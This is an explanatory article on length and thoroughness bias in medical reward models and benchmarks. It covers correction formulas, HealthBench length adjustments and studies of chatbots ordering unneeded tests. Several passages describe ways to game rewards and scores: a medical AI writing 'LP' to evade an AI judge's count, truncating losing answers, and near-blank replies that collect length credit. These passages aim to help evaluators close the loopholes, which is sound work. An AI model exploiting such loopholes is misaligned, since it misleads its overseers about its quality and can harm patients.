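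Suppose the reward model has thoroughness bias as well as length bias, and adds 0.05 to the score for each excess diagnosis or test, on top of the 0.2 per 100 words. Answer A has no excess items. B has 14 (11 diagnoses and three tests), and D has 17 (11 diagnoses and six tests).

| Answer | Words | Quality | Reward | Minus 0.2 per 100 words | Minus 0.45 per 100 words | Minus 0.2 per 100 words and 0.05 per excess item |
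|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1.0 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B | 420 | 0.7 | 2.24 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| D | 60 | 0.4 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

Subtracting exactly the right length term now leaves A in last place. It also widens D's lead over A from 0.13 to 0.25, because A is twice as long as D and so loses twice as much.

A developer who estimated α from the scores would probably get more than 0.2, since excess items usually add words. If answers gain five excess items per 100 words, and their average quality is the same at every length, the items' effect adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the estimate, making α 0.45. Correcting with this α would put A ahead of B, so a developer who tested only those two answers would think the problem was solved. But D would still beat A by 0.40, and a medical AI trained on the corrected scores would learn to write lists like D.

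The more elaborate methods miss the same problem. D follows an instruction to use 100 words or fewer, which is what the response-conditioned method rewards. Huang and colleagues also fitted their curve to the number of headings, list items and bold phrases, which raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points on average. But this correction would penalize a bulleted list of warning signs and not D, which has no formatting. Fein and colleagues warn that when unwanted features of the preference data are correlated, removing one can shift the bias to another instead of eliminating it.

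The steep α also causes errors in the opposite direction. For example, a 72-year-old on a blood thinner has had a new headache and a tender scalp since a minor fall. The patient could have giant cell arteritis, which needs blood tests and prompt steroids, or bleeding around the brain, which needs a CT scan. A complete answer covers both in 450 words and has a quality of 1.5, while a 150-word answer covers only the arteritis and has a quality of 1.1. Neither answer has excess content.

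The uncorrected rewards are 2.40 for the complete answer and 1.40 for the shorter one. With α at 0.2, the complete answer leads by 0.40, exactly its advantage in quality. With α at 0.45, it trails by 0.35. Any α above 0.33 reverses the order, so training teaches the medical AI to leave out the CT scan. The complete answer loses because other long answers in the data used for the fit were full of needless tests.

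### Which correction suits clinical data

The answer about the 32-year-old needs about 120 words and the one about the 72-year-old needs about 450, so a correction that treats all questions alike will be wrong for at least one of them. This is a problem for a single penalty or a pooled curve, as well as for ODIN and FiMi-RM, which aim for no correlation between reward and length across the whole dataset.

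ALBM has the most suitable form because its weight can differ between questions, so it could learn that the 72-year-old's question needs a longer answer. But the weight can't depend on what the extra words contain, so 300 words on a CT scan and 300 words on rare diseases would get a similar length bonus. ALBM would therefore be a poor choice on its own, even with corrected labels.

Removing a direction is attractive for a downloaded reward model because it needs only a few hundred examples and no retraining. The examples should be pairs of clinical answers altered to differ only in padding. If the longer versions also contain more advice, the direction will capture completeness along with length, and removing it could make the reward model less sensitive to omissions. Skywork-Llama-8B's result is a reason to measure the effect on each reward model before relying on this method.

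For most developers, a better starting point is to keep the simple subtraction but estimate α more carefully. With several answers to each question, and omission and excess points for each answer, they can fit

reward = average for the question + γ × length + δ × omission points + ε × excess points

and subtract only γ × length. The question average prevents the fit from treating a complicated case's longer answers as bias. The two point totals keep omissions and excess content out of γ, as in the regression on clinicians' votes. In the headache example, γ would come out close to 0.2 instead of 0.45, and the 72-year-old's complete answer would keep its lead. None of the six studies tested this version, so a developer would have to check it on held-out cases.

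### Adding a penalty for excess content

Better length correction still leaves answer D in front. To lower its score, the reward has to depend on what the answer recommends:

final reward = reward − γ × length − κ × excess points − μ × omission points

The last column of the table shows the scores after applying the correct length term and deducting 0.05 per excess item. They match the true qualities, with A first and D last. The penalty corrects D's score because it applies to each unneeded item, however briefly the answer mentions it. It doesn't lower the score of the complete answer for the 72-year-old, because that case requires the CT scan.

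If the fitted ε is positive, setting κ equal to it only cancels the reward model's bonus for excess content. For a needless lumbar puncture to lower an answer's score, κ has to be larger than ε, by an amount that clinicians decide based on the harm involved. κ has to be positive even when ε is zero, because the reward model then does not penalize excess content.

The omission penalty is needed because an empty answer contains no excess. Without μ, the medical AI could raise its reward by recommending less and less, until it resembled NOHARM's "do nothing" adviser. For critical items, such as the signs that need urgent care, μ should be large enough that leaving them out always lowers the reward, however many excess points the answer also drops.

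Counting takes the most work. Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than clinicians can read, so an AI judge has to check each one against the standard for the case, and its mistakes become part of the reward. For example, if the judge fails to recognise "LP" as a lumbar puncture, the medical AI can learn to write "LP" so that the test isn't counted. Clinicians should therefore recheck a sample of the highest-scoring answers during training, when such tricks are most likely to appear.

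## Comparing medical models with length held constant

The AI judges and rubrics used to compare finished medical models can give longer answers higher scores, just as reward models do, so a model can rank higher by writing more. A length-controlled evaluation estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

Evaluators can account for length in two ways. When a judge picks the better of two answers, they can use a regression to predict the win rate at equal length. When each answer gets a rubric score, they can deduct a set number of points per character.

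### Predicting the win rate at equal length

The regression method comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a general benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois and colleagues explain each probability with three terms:

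P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. Chatbot Arena's style control makes a similar adjustment to human votes.

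The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. The length term is 0.76φ for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96φ for one two standard deviations longer, and further length adds almost nothing. Suppose φ is 0.8 and the other two terms add up to −0.2. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then has a 60% chance of winning, compared with 45% if the two answers were the same length.

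To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate rose from 22.9% with concise answers to 64.3% with detailed ones, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older GPT-4 that wrote short answers moved up 20 places in the ranking when length was controlled.

Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is modest support, because the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07) and Arena voters themselves favor longer answers.

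A developer who knows the method can exploit it by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving the good ones at full length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the adjusted win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced it to 12.2%. A simpler method, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was far easier to exploit, and the same truncation raised its result by 40.8 points.

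The method has not yet been tested on clinical questions, and it assumes that equal length is the right basis for comparison. Like style control, it can underrate a model whose longer answers win because they include useful content, such as the signs that need urgent care.

### Deducting points per character

Many health benchmarks score each answer against a rubric, with no second answer for comparison. Most of the points on OpenAI's HealthBench are for mentioning something, which favours longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores, which run from 0 to 100:

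adjusted score = raw score − rate × (characters − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 2,000 characters (roughly 330 words) keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The rate is 2.99 points on HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a set of especially difficult HealthBench questions. It is 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' own requests, and only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where recent models all score about 95.

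The adjustment has a dramatic effect on HealthBench. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of OpenAI's recent models, and GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the lowest:

GPT-5.1: 64.2 − 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000) / 500 = 50.9

GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.6 − 2.99 × (1,764 − 2,000) / 500 = 57.0

| Model | Mean characters | Raw score | Adjusted score | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 1 | 8 |
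| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 4 | 2= |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 7 | 2= |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 8 | 6 |

The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.06. But every model except GPT-5.1 has an adjusted score between 54.0 and 57.7, and OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models, so the order of those seven means little.

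GPT-5.1's fall also depends on the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes it at any rate above 1.75 points per 500 characters. At the rate of 1.47 points used for HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.1 would have stayed ahead, 57.7 to 56.3.

On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment leaves all eight models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first with 64.1 raw and 60.5 adjusted, and GPT-5.1 comes last with 48.0 and 39.6. Because the deduction is linear, the order is also the same at every rate between zero and the full deduction. Sol's lead on this benchmark is therefore much firmer evidence than its rise on HealthBench.

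### Estimating the rate by asking for longer answers

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, estimated a rate for their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench. Its open-ended part has 852 short clinical scenarios and 365 laboratory reports, all in Chinese. An answer's score is the share of rubric points it earns, from 0 to 1, but any safety-critical error makes the score zero.

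They took a third of these questions and asked two models for a concise, an ordinary and a detailed interpretation of each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. For each model and type of question, they fitted a straight line to the three pairs of average length and score. The table shows each line's slope as the gain in score per 1,000 characters.

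| Model | Clinical scenarios | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 | 0.057 |

The benchmark used the average, 0.058, as the rate for all ten models. On HealthBench's scale, that is 2.9 points per 500 characters, almost the same as OpenAI's 2.99. The match is probably a coincidence, since a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter.

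The benchmark also has its own zero point, the length at which an answer neither gains nor loses points. OpenAI sets its zero point at 2,000 characters. Zhao, Yang and colleagues use the median length of all ten models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for the scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports.

Moving the zero point raises or lowers every model's score by about the same amount, so it hardly affects the ranking. But if the zero point is a median, it changes whenever someone adds a model to the benchmark, so adjusted scores from two editions may not be comparable.

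The adjustment changed the rankings much less than on HealthBench. For the laboratory reports, all ten models kept their places. For the scenarios, the rank correlation between raw and adjusted scores was 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the longest answers, fell from second to fourth, and Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote some of the shortest answers, rose from sixth to fifth. Even the lowest of the four estimated rates would have produced these changes, because the models that swapped places had nearly equal raw scores.

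### KMed-31B before and after adjustment

KMed-31B is a medical model that the Korean company NAVER trained from Google's Gemma-4-31B. Its developers compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using OpenAI's adjustment and GPT-5-mini as the grader. The table gives the results without extended reasoning.

| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
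|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has the best raw score but comes third after adjustment for length, and its gain over Gemma shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. The size of the deductions implies that its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

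On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol before the length adjustment and lower after it. The deductions imply that Claude's responses average about 5,500 characters and Sol's about 3,100. Claude would still lead if the penalty were below about 1.2 points per 500 characters, so neither model is clearly better on this evidence.

Adjusting for length also affected a decision NAVER's team made during training, when it compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. One added up the points for each criterion, and the other had an AI judge read the whole rubric and give a single overall rating. Adding up points gave the better raw score on HealthBench Hard, 56.2 against 50.5, but produced answers about twice as long. After adjustment, adding up points scored 3.8 and the overall rating scored 31.9. The team chose the overall rating despite its lower raw score.

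### What the rate measures

A model asked for more detail writes more words, but it also names more causes, explains more results and gives more advice. A rate estimated by asking for more detail therefore does not measure length bias. Zhao, Yang and colleagues accept that their slope combines the effects of length and content. If physicians wrote a criterion because patients need certain advice, an answer deserves the points for including that advice.

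KMed-31B's longer answers did contain more of what the physicians wanted. On HealthBench Hard, they scored 45.8 for completeness and 44.0 for accuracy, compared with 21.4 and 34.9 for Gemma's answers. Their communication quality was lower, at 69.8 compared with 73.0. A deduction for length removes some of the gain in accuracy along with any reward for padding.

Grading padded copies of the answers would give a better estimate of length bias. If padding changes the scores from HealthBench's graders as little as it changed those from the rubric-guided judges in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, very little of the 2.99 points is length bias.

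The deduction can still be reasonable as a penalty for taking up the reader's time. At HealthBench's rate, another 500 characters must add about three points to be worth including. But that rate reflects how many points extra detail usually earns, not how much a long answer burdens a patient or a busy doctor. Clinicians would have to judge that burden, and they might well set different rates for a message to a patient and a specialist's report.

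### One rate for simple and complex cases

A single penalty rate deducts the same amount for every extra character, however complicated the case. For the 72-year-old with a tender scalp and a recent fall, the complete answer is 300 words longer than the one that leaves out the CT scan. At six characters per word, that is 1,800 characters, which lowers the complete answer's score by 10.8 points on HealthBench and 5.3 on HealthBench Professional.

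Suppose the CT scan is worth 10% of the rubric's points and the two answers score the same on everything else. The complete answer then scores 4.7 points higher at HealthBench Professional's rate but 0.8 points lower at HealthBench's. Answer B to the simple headache question is also 300 words longer than answer A, so it loses the same 10.8 points at HealthBench's rate, although its extra words are recommendations for needless tests.

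The rate itself has to change for complex cases, because a more generous zero point would raise both answers' scores equally. An evaluator could estimate the rate separately for each type of question, or use a curve that flattens as answers get longer, like the tanh in AlpacaEval. With a flattening curve, though, a model that already writes very long answers could add another page with almost no penalty.

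Each line for Med Evidence Bench is based on only three average lengths, too few to show that the relationship is straight. Scores on clinical rubrics may instead follow a curve that flattens early, like the one Zhao, Cai and colleagues found in general chat.

### Writing to the penalty

OpenAI does not mention the penalty in its prompts to the models, but the formula is public, so developers can design their systems around it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system in which several AI agents research a question, reason about it and write the answer. They told the agent that writes the answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and had another agent trim the result to 3,000. The instructions were to cut filler but keep drug doses, warning signs and every candidate diagnosis.

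The average answer on HealthBench Professional shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the adjusted score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gain mainly to the smaller length penalty. They also believe the shorter answers kept their clinical content, since slightly fewer answers scored zero (80, down from 83).

Their figures suggest that some content was lost. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the penalty by 4.7 points, but the adjusted score rose by only 1.1, so the raw score must have fallen by about 3.6 points, from roughly 68.7 to 65.0. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same answers in place of GPT-5.4, the score fell by 1.9 points. The 1.1-point gain is also smaller than the score's standard error of about 2.3 points, so it may be due to chance.

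Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that a penalty on every character can discourage references, caveats and contraindications that a patient needs. In their data, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 on the rubric, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. They conclude that short answers leave out needed content.

But that comparison mixes different questions. About a third of the benchmark's conversations come from doctors trying to make the AI fail, and a short, low-scoring answer may be a refusal or a reply to an unusually hard request. The fall in MDIA's raw score after the cap is better evidence for the objection, because the scores before and after come from the same questions. Their suggestions are sensible either way: having clinicians check how length relates to quality, testing whether that relation flattens, and leaving references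 out of the character count.

The credit for short answers creates a different loophole. A blank answer earns no rubric points, but the formula would still give it 12.0 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. The second figure is close to the 18.5 that Gemma-4-31B scored by answering the questions. A developer could raise a model's average by making it reply with a single sentence whenever it expects to do badly, much like the trick that inflated scores on AlpacaEval. Giving no credit to answers that miss a critical item would close most of this loophole. Med Evidence Bench has a similar rule, but it applies to errors in what the answer says, so it would rarely affect a blank answer.

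MDIA's instruction to keep every candidate diagnosis but cut the surrounding prose is also risky. Taken far enough, it produces the terse list of 14 diagnoses and six tests, which would gain almost 10 points for brevity on HealthBench.

### What to report

An evaluator should publish the raw score, the adjusted score, the mean length and the adjustment rate, and explain how the rate was chosen. The first three let readers work out whether a lead depends on the adjustment. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench, the raw gap is 8.6 points and the length gap is 2,458 characters, so the break-even rate is 1.75 points per 500 characters. The break-even rate is worth printing next to any reversal.

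How the rate is estimated determines what the correction removes. A rate from padded answers estimates length bias, while a rate from requests for detail also includes the value of the added content. The report should name the models and questions behind the estimate and give its uncertainty. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the clinical scenarios, the 95% interval ran from 0.056 to 0.104 per 1,000 characters, a nearly twofold range.

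Without these labels, readers can easily compare a raw score with an adjusted one. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives GPT-5.4 a score of 48.1 on HealthBench Professional, against 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for physicians. The 48.1 matches the adjusted score in OpenAI's system card, which lists a raw score of 51.9. Comparing that 48.1 with KMed-31B's raw score of 50.2 would put KMed-31B ahead, although its adjusted score is 43.1.

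The report should also name the grader and the date. GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score on HealthBench Hard is 31.1 in OpenAI's system card but 38.6 in NAVER's tests, which used a different grader. The date matters because published figures can change. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the model's HealthBench values on September 22 because the original evaluations were misconfigured.

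A medical evaluator should also break the results down by type of question. A model that writes 800 characters for a simple headache and 3,200 for a complicated case averages 2,000, so it would receive the same total deduction for length as a model that writes 2,000 for both.

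## Counting unneeded diagnoses and tests in a model's advice

A length adjustment barely penalizes an unneeded scan. "Also order a brain MRI scan" adds about 30 characters, which lowers an answer's score by 0.18 points out of 100 at HealthBench's rate. An evaluator therefore has to count a medical AI's recommendations to find out whether it recommends too much.

### Precision, recall and cost

A language model can list every test and diagnosis in the answer, and clinicians then mark each one as warranted or not against the standard for the case. Optional items drop out of the calculation. Two shares summarise the rest:

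precision = warranted items recommended / all items recommended

recall = warranted items recommended / all warranted items

Suppose a case warrants four tests. One answer recommends eight tests, including three of the four. Another recommends only those three.

| Answer | Tests recommended | Warranted tests among them | Precision | Recall | Cost at $200 a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long list | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 75% | $1,600 |
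| Short list | 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% | $600 |

Both answers miss the same test, so recall alone would rate them equal. The extra $1,000 buys five tests the patient did not need.

The same calculations work for diagnoses. Answer B to the 32-year-old's headache question names the one required diagnosis, two optional ones and 11 that would not change what anyone does. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 1 in 12, or 8%.

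That patient needs no tests, so recall for tests is undefined. Precision is also undefined for an answer like A that recommends none, so an evaluator who averages precision over cases would have to drop A's perfect result. The evaluator should therefore add the number of unneeded tests per answer, which is zero for A and three for B. B's count rises to 22 if the evaluator counts each item of the blood panel separately, so the report should state the counting rule.

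### Simulated patients in China

*Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured overtesting in the advice of ERNIE Bot 3.5, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Two people trained to play patients, one with unstable angina and one with asthma, held 384 consultations with the chatbot between December 2023 and April 2024. They followed fixed scripts but varied details such as age and wealth. The study compared the advice with Chinese clinical guidelines and found that ERNIE Bot recommended at least one unnecessary test in 91.9% of consultations and at least one inappropriate drug in 57.8%.

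In February 2025, researchers ran 40 consultations each with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary care physicians in the city of Luohe, using the same two conditions.

| | ERNIE Bot | Physicians | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Correct drug | 94.3% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tests per consultation | 3.09 | 2.78 | 3.65 | 4.93 |
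| Any unnecessary test | 91.9% | 35.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Drugs per consultation | 4.09 | 0.65 | 5.50 | 5.93 |
| Any inappropriate drug | 57.8% | 20.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The chatbots look far more wasteful than the physicians when measured by the share of visits with any unnecessary test, but that share tends to rise with the number of tests ordered. If each test independently had a 40% chance of being unneeded, a doctor who ordered one test per visit would have at least one unneeded test in 40% of visits, and a doctor who ordered five would have at least one in 92%. Si and colleagues also compared the share of tests and drugs that were unnecessary, and found the chatbots close to the physicians. The physicians probably ordered more than one unneeded test in some visits and none in most.

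The total number of drugs still matters to patients, because someone prescribed six has more to take and more chances of a side effect than someone prescribed one, even if the same share of each list is inappropriate.

The quality scores have the opposite problem, because they reward long lists. A consultation's diagnosis counted as correct if any of those listed matched, and drugs were scored the same way. When Si and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis, ERNIE Bot's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 55.5%. Its first drug was correct in 86.2% of consultations. The chatbots still did much better than these physicians, who diagnosed only a quarter of the cases, so a developer would not want to reduce overtesting by making the model imitate the physicians.

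### Emergency visits in 2024

In an older study with a much larger sample, *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo the history and examination notes from real emergency department visits and asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. They used 10,000 visits for each decision, half of which had ended in that action. They also drew a sample of 1,000 visits that reflected how often the hospital actually took each action, and had a resident physician answer the same questions.

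The table shows precision and recall calculated from their counts for those 1,000 visits. "Strict" means that GPT-4-turbo was instructed to suggest the action only if absolutely required.

| Decision | Physician: precision, recall | GPT-4-turbo: precision, recall | GPT-4-turbo, strict: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 66%, 63% | 29%, over 99% | 34%, 98% |
| Scan | 83%, 84% | 75%, 89% | 80%, 80% |
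| Antibiotics | 40%, 56% | 48%, 62% | 51%, 55% |

GPT-4-turbo would have admitted 805 of the 1,000 patients, whereas the hospital had admitted 238. It recommended scans only somewhat more readily than the physician, and it was more accurate both in recommending antibiotics and in withholding them. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to recommend action on admission, scans and antibiotics alike. Both models are now outdated, but the differences between GPT-4-turbo's results show why one type of decision isn't enough to call a model "cautious".

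The strict prompt made GPT-4-turbo recommend fewer scans, including fewer of the ones patients had received. A prompt like this mostly shifts the threshold for recommending a scan and does little to help the model identify which patients need one.

Precision also depends on how common the action is. The same model with the same prompt had a precision of 57% for admission in the half-and-half sample and 29% in the realistic one. A benchmark made up mostly of sick patients will therefore make an overtesting model look better than it would in a clinic.

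This study scored models against what the hospital did, which is not always what the patient needed. If the emergency doctors ordered a needless scan, a model that also recommended it received credit.

### Harm against overburden

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' judgement as the standard instead. Three physicians read each case and decided by majority whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test, referral or other resource. The study plotted two error rates for each model. The harm rate mainly measures necessary care that the model failed to recommend, and the overburden rate measures unnecessary care that it recommended.

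The ten physicians had low rates of both overburden and harm, while most of the five models had higher overburden rates. GPT-4o was proprietary, and the other four were open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B overburdened less than several others on whether to manage at home, but its advice did more harm when the wording changed. DeepSeek-R1-32B often scored badly on both measures.

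Much of this would not have shown up in plain accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the physicians' majority on 89.7% of decisions, and individual physicians did so on 90.5%. But most cases called for the same answer, so a model could score around 84% by giving that answer every time. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, Llama scored 0.52 and the physicians 0.69.

The models' advice also changed with the patient's tone. The researchers reworded messages to sound more emphatic ("my arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze") or more hesitant, and in other versions changed or removed the patient's gender. Emphatic wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points. Because some rewordings may have changed the medical picture, the researchers also measured accuracy on only the cases where the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6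 points across all the rewordings, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. An evaluator who measures overtesting only on neatly written cases may underestimate it for worried patients.

A model can favour false alarms over missed cases even when the question involves no test. Liu and colleagues found that four open-weight models mostly failed to adjust when told how serious each error was. They also had the models classify 768 women as at high or low risk of diabetes without that information. The models flagged 88% to 98% of the women with the disease, but also 51% to 72% of those without it. Their internal activations ranked the patients about as well as conventional statistical models do, so the false alarms came largely from a low threshold for "high risk", set as though a missed case were much worse than a false alarm. When the prompt said the two errors were equally serious, all four models moved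 towards "low risk". This is one dataset with a yes-or-no label, so it shows that these older models lean towards "high risk" by default, but not how many tests they would order.

### Putting a price on the workup

With a price list, an evaluator can add a blood count and an MRI into one total. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests, and a language model with the full case file provides each result. If the file doesn't contain a result, the model generates a plausible one, because a missing result would let the player infer that the test was irrelevant.

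Each visit costs $300, however many questions the player asks during it. For each test, a language model finds the billing code that American hospitals use, and the software looks up the price in one large health system's 2023 list. This method priced over 98% of requests, and a language model estimated the rest.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
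| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, another picks the tests that best separate them, and a third objects to expensive tests that add little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic reaction, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

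The physicians' row should be read with some caution, because the 21 generalists could not look anything up or consult a specialist, and they saw only the 56 most recent cases. More importantly for overtesting, every patient in the benchmark was ill, and none had a harmless complaint like the 32-year-old's headache. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. The tests o3 ordered were expensive, at $7,850, but some of that money bought correct diagnoses that lower-spending players missed.

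Price is also a poor guide to harm. A lumbar puncture can cost less than an MRI but is more likely to hurt the patient, so cost can supplement a clinician's list of unneeded tests but can't replace it.

### MedAction and the newer models

*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports precision, recall and cost for a similar task built from published case reports. On 300 rare-disease cases, GPT-5.4 diagnosed 82% correctly, and its tests had 42% precision and 60% recall. The older o3-mini diagnosed 67% correctly, with higher precision (54%) but lower recall (47%).

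Precision here measures overlap with the tests in the case report, so the 58% of GPT-5.4's tests that don't match were not necessarily unneeded. A case report leaves out many reasonable tests and includes some redundant ones. For example, a routine blood count lowers the model's precision if it isn't in the report.

A clinician's judgment is more informative, and Hsu and colleagues obtained one for 100 of the cases. An experienced clinician, who did not know which model was which, judged 35.8% of o3-mini's tests redundant. For II-Medical-8B, a small medical model, the share was 49.1% before training on MedAction's example workups and 18.4% after. The model also diagnosed 66% of cases correctly after training, up from 44%. Only one clinician rated the tests, and another might have judged more or fewer of them redundant.

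The cost figures come from Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model that the researchers trained further with reinforcement learning. They priced the tests it recommended in 100 cases using the fees that Medicare, the US public insurer, pays.

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Test cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 46% | $841 |
| o3-mini | 62% | $1,162 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after MedAction training | 70% | $1,011 |

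The trained model's investigations cost 13% less than o3-mini's, and it was right more often. They cost more than the untrained model's because it investigated for longer, averaging 4.1 rounds compared with 3.0. A developer who looked only at cost would have preferred the untrained model, which stopped early and was wrong more than half the time. These dollar figures are not comparable with those of Nori and colleagues, who used a hospital's price list.

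GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these studies, and it predates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the others date from 2023 to 2025. The overtesting rates in these studies may not hold for newer models, so a developer should repeat the count on any model it plans to release.

### Models that ordered about as much as doctors

Not every model overtests on every task. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases* (Yao, Chae et al., 2025) compared the scans ordered by two models with those doctors had ordered for 117 emergency presentations at a Boston hospital. The doctors ordered an average of 1.41 scans per case and Llama 3 ordered 1.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet-3.5 ordered 1.83, or 30% more than the doctors.

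The study defines accuracy as the share of ordered scans that were appropriate, which was 61.5% for Llama 3, 58.0% for Claude and 39.3% for the doctors. Each model ordered imaging for a patient who needed none in 6.9% of cases, and the doctors did so in 7.8%. These rates can be low even though around 40% of the models' scans were inappropriate, because they exclude unneeded scans for patients who needed at least one.

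However, the models only matched each patient to one of 224 topics in the American College of Radiology's guidelines, and ordinary software then looked up which scans the guidelines recommend for that topic. When Claude chose scans directly, it frequently ordered unnecessary ones and sometimes left out necessary ones. The guideline lookup reduced both errors. These results are good evidence that a system can avoid overtesting, but weaker evidence that the model inside it doesn't tend to overtest.

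Other results suggest that models can also recommend too little care. GPT-4-turbo recommended antibiotics less often than the emergency physician, and most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of as many as 52% of emergencies. A model can order needless blood tests for one patient and fail to send another to hospital, so an evaluator should report unneeded care and missed care separately for each type of decision.

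### Why a model might overtest

None of these studies traces overtesting to a reward model. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and human preference may contribute, and Nori and colleagues suspect that the cause is habits models acquire after their initial training. Neither group tested its explanation, and several other causes could produce the same figures.

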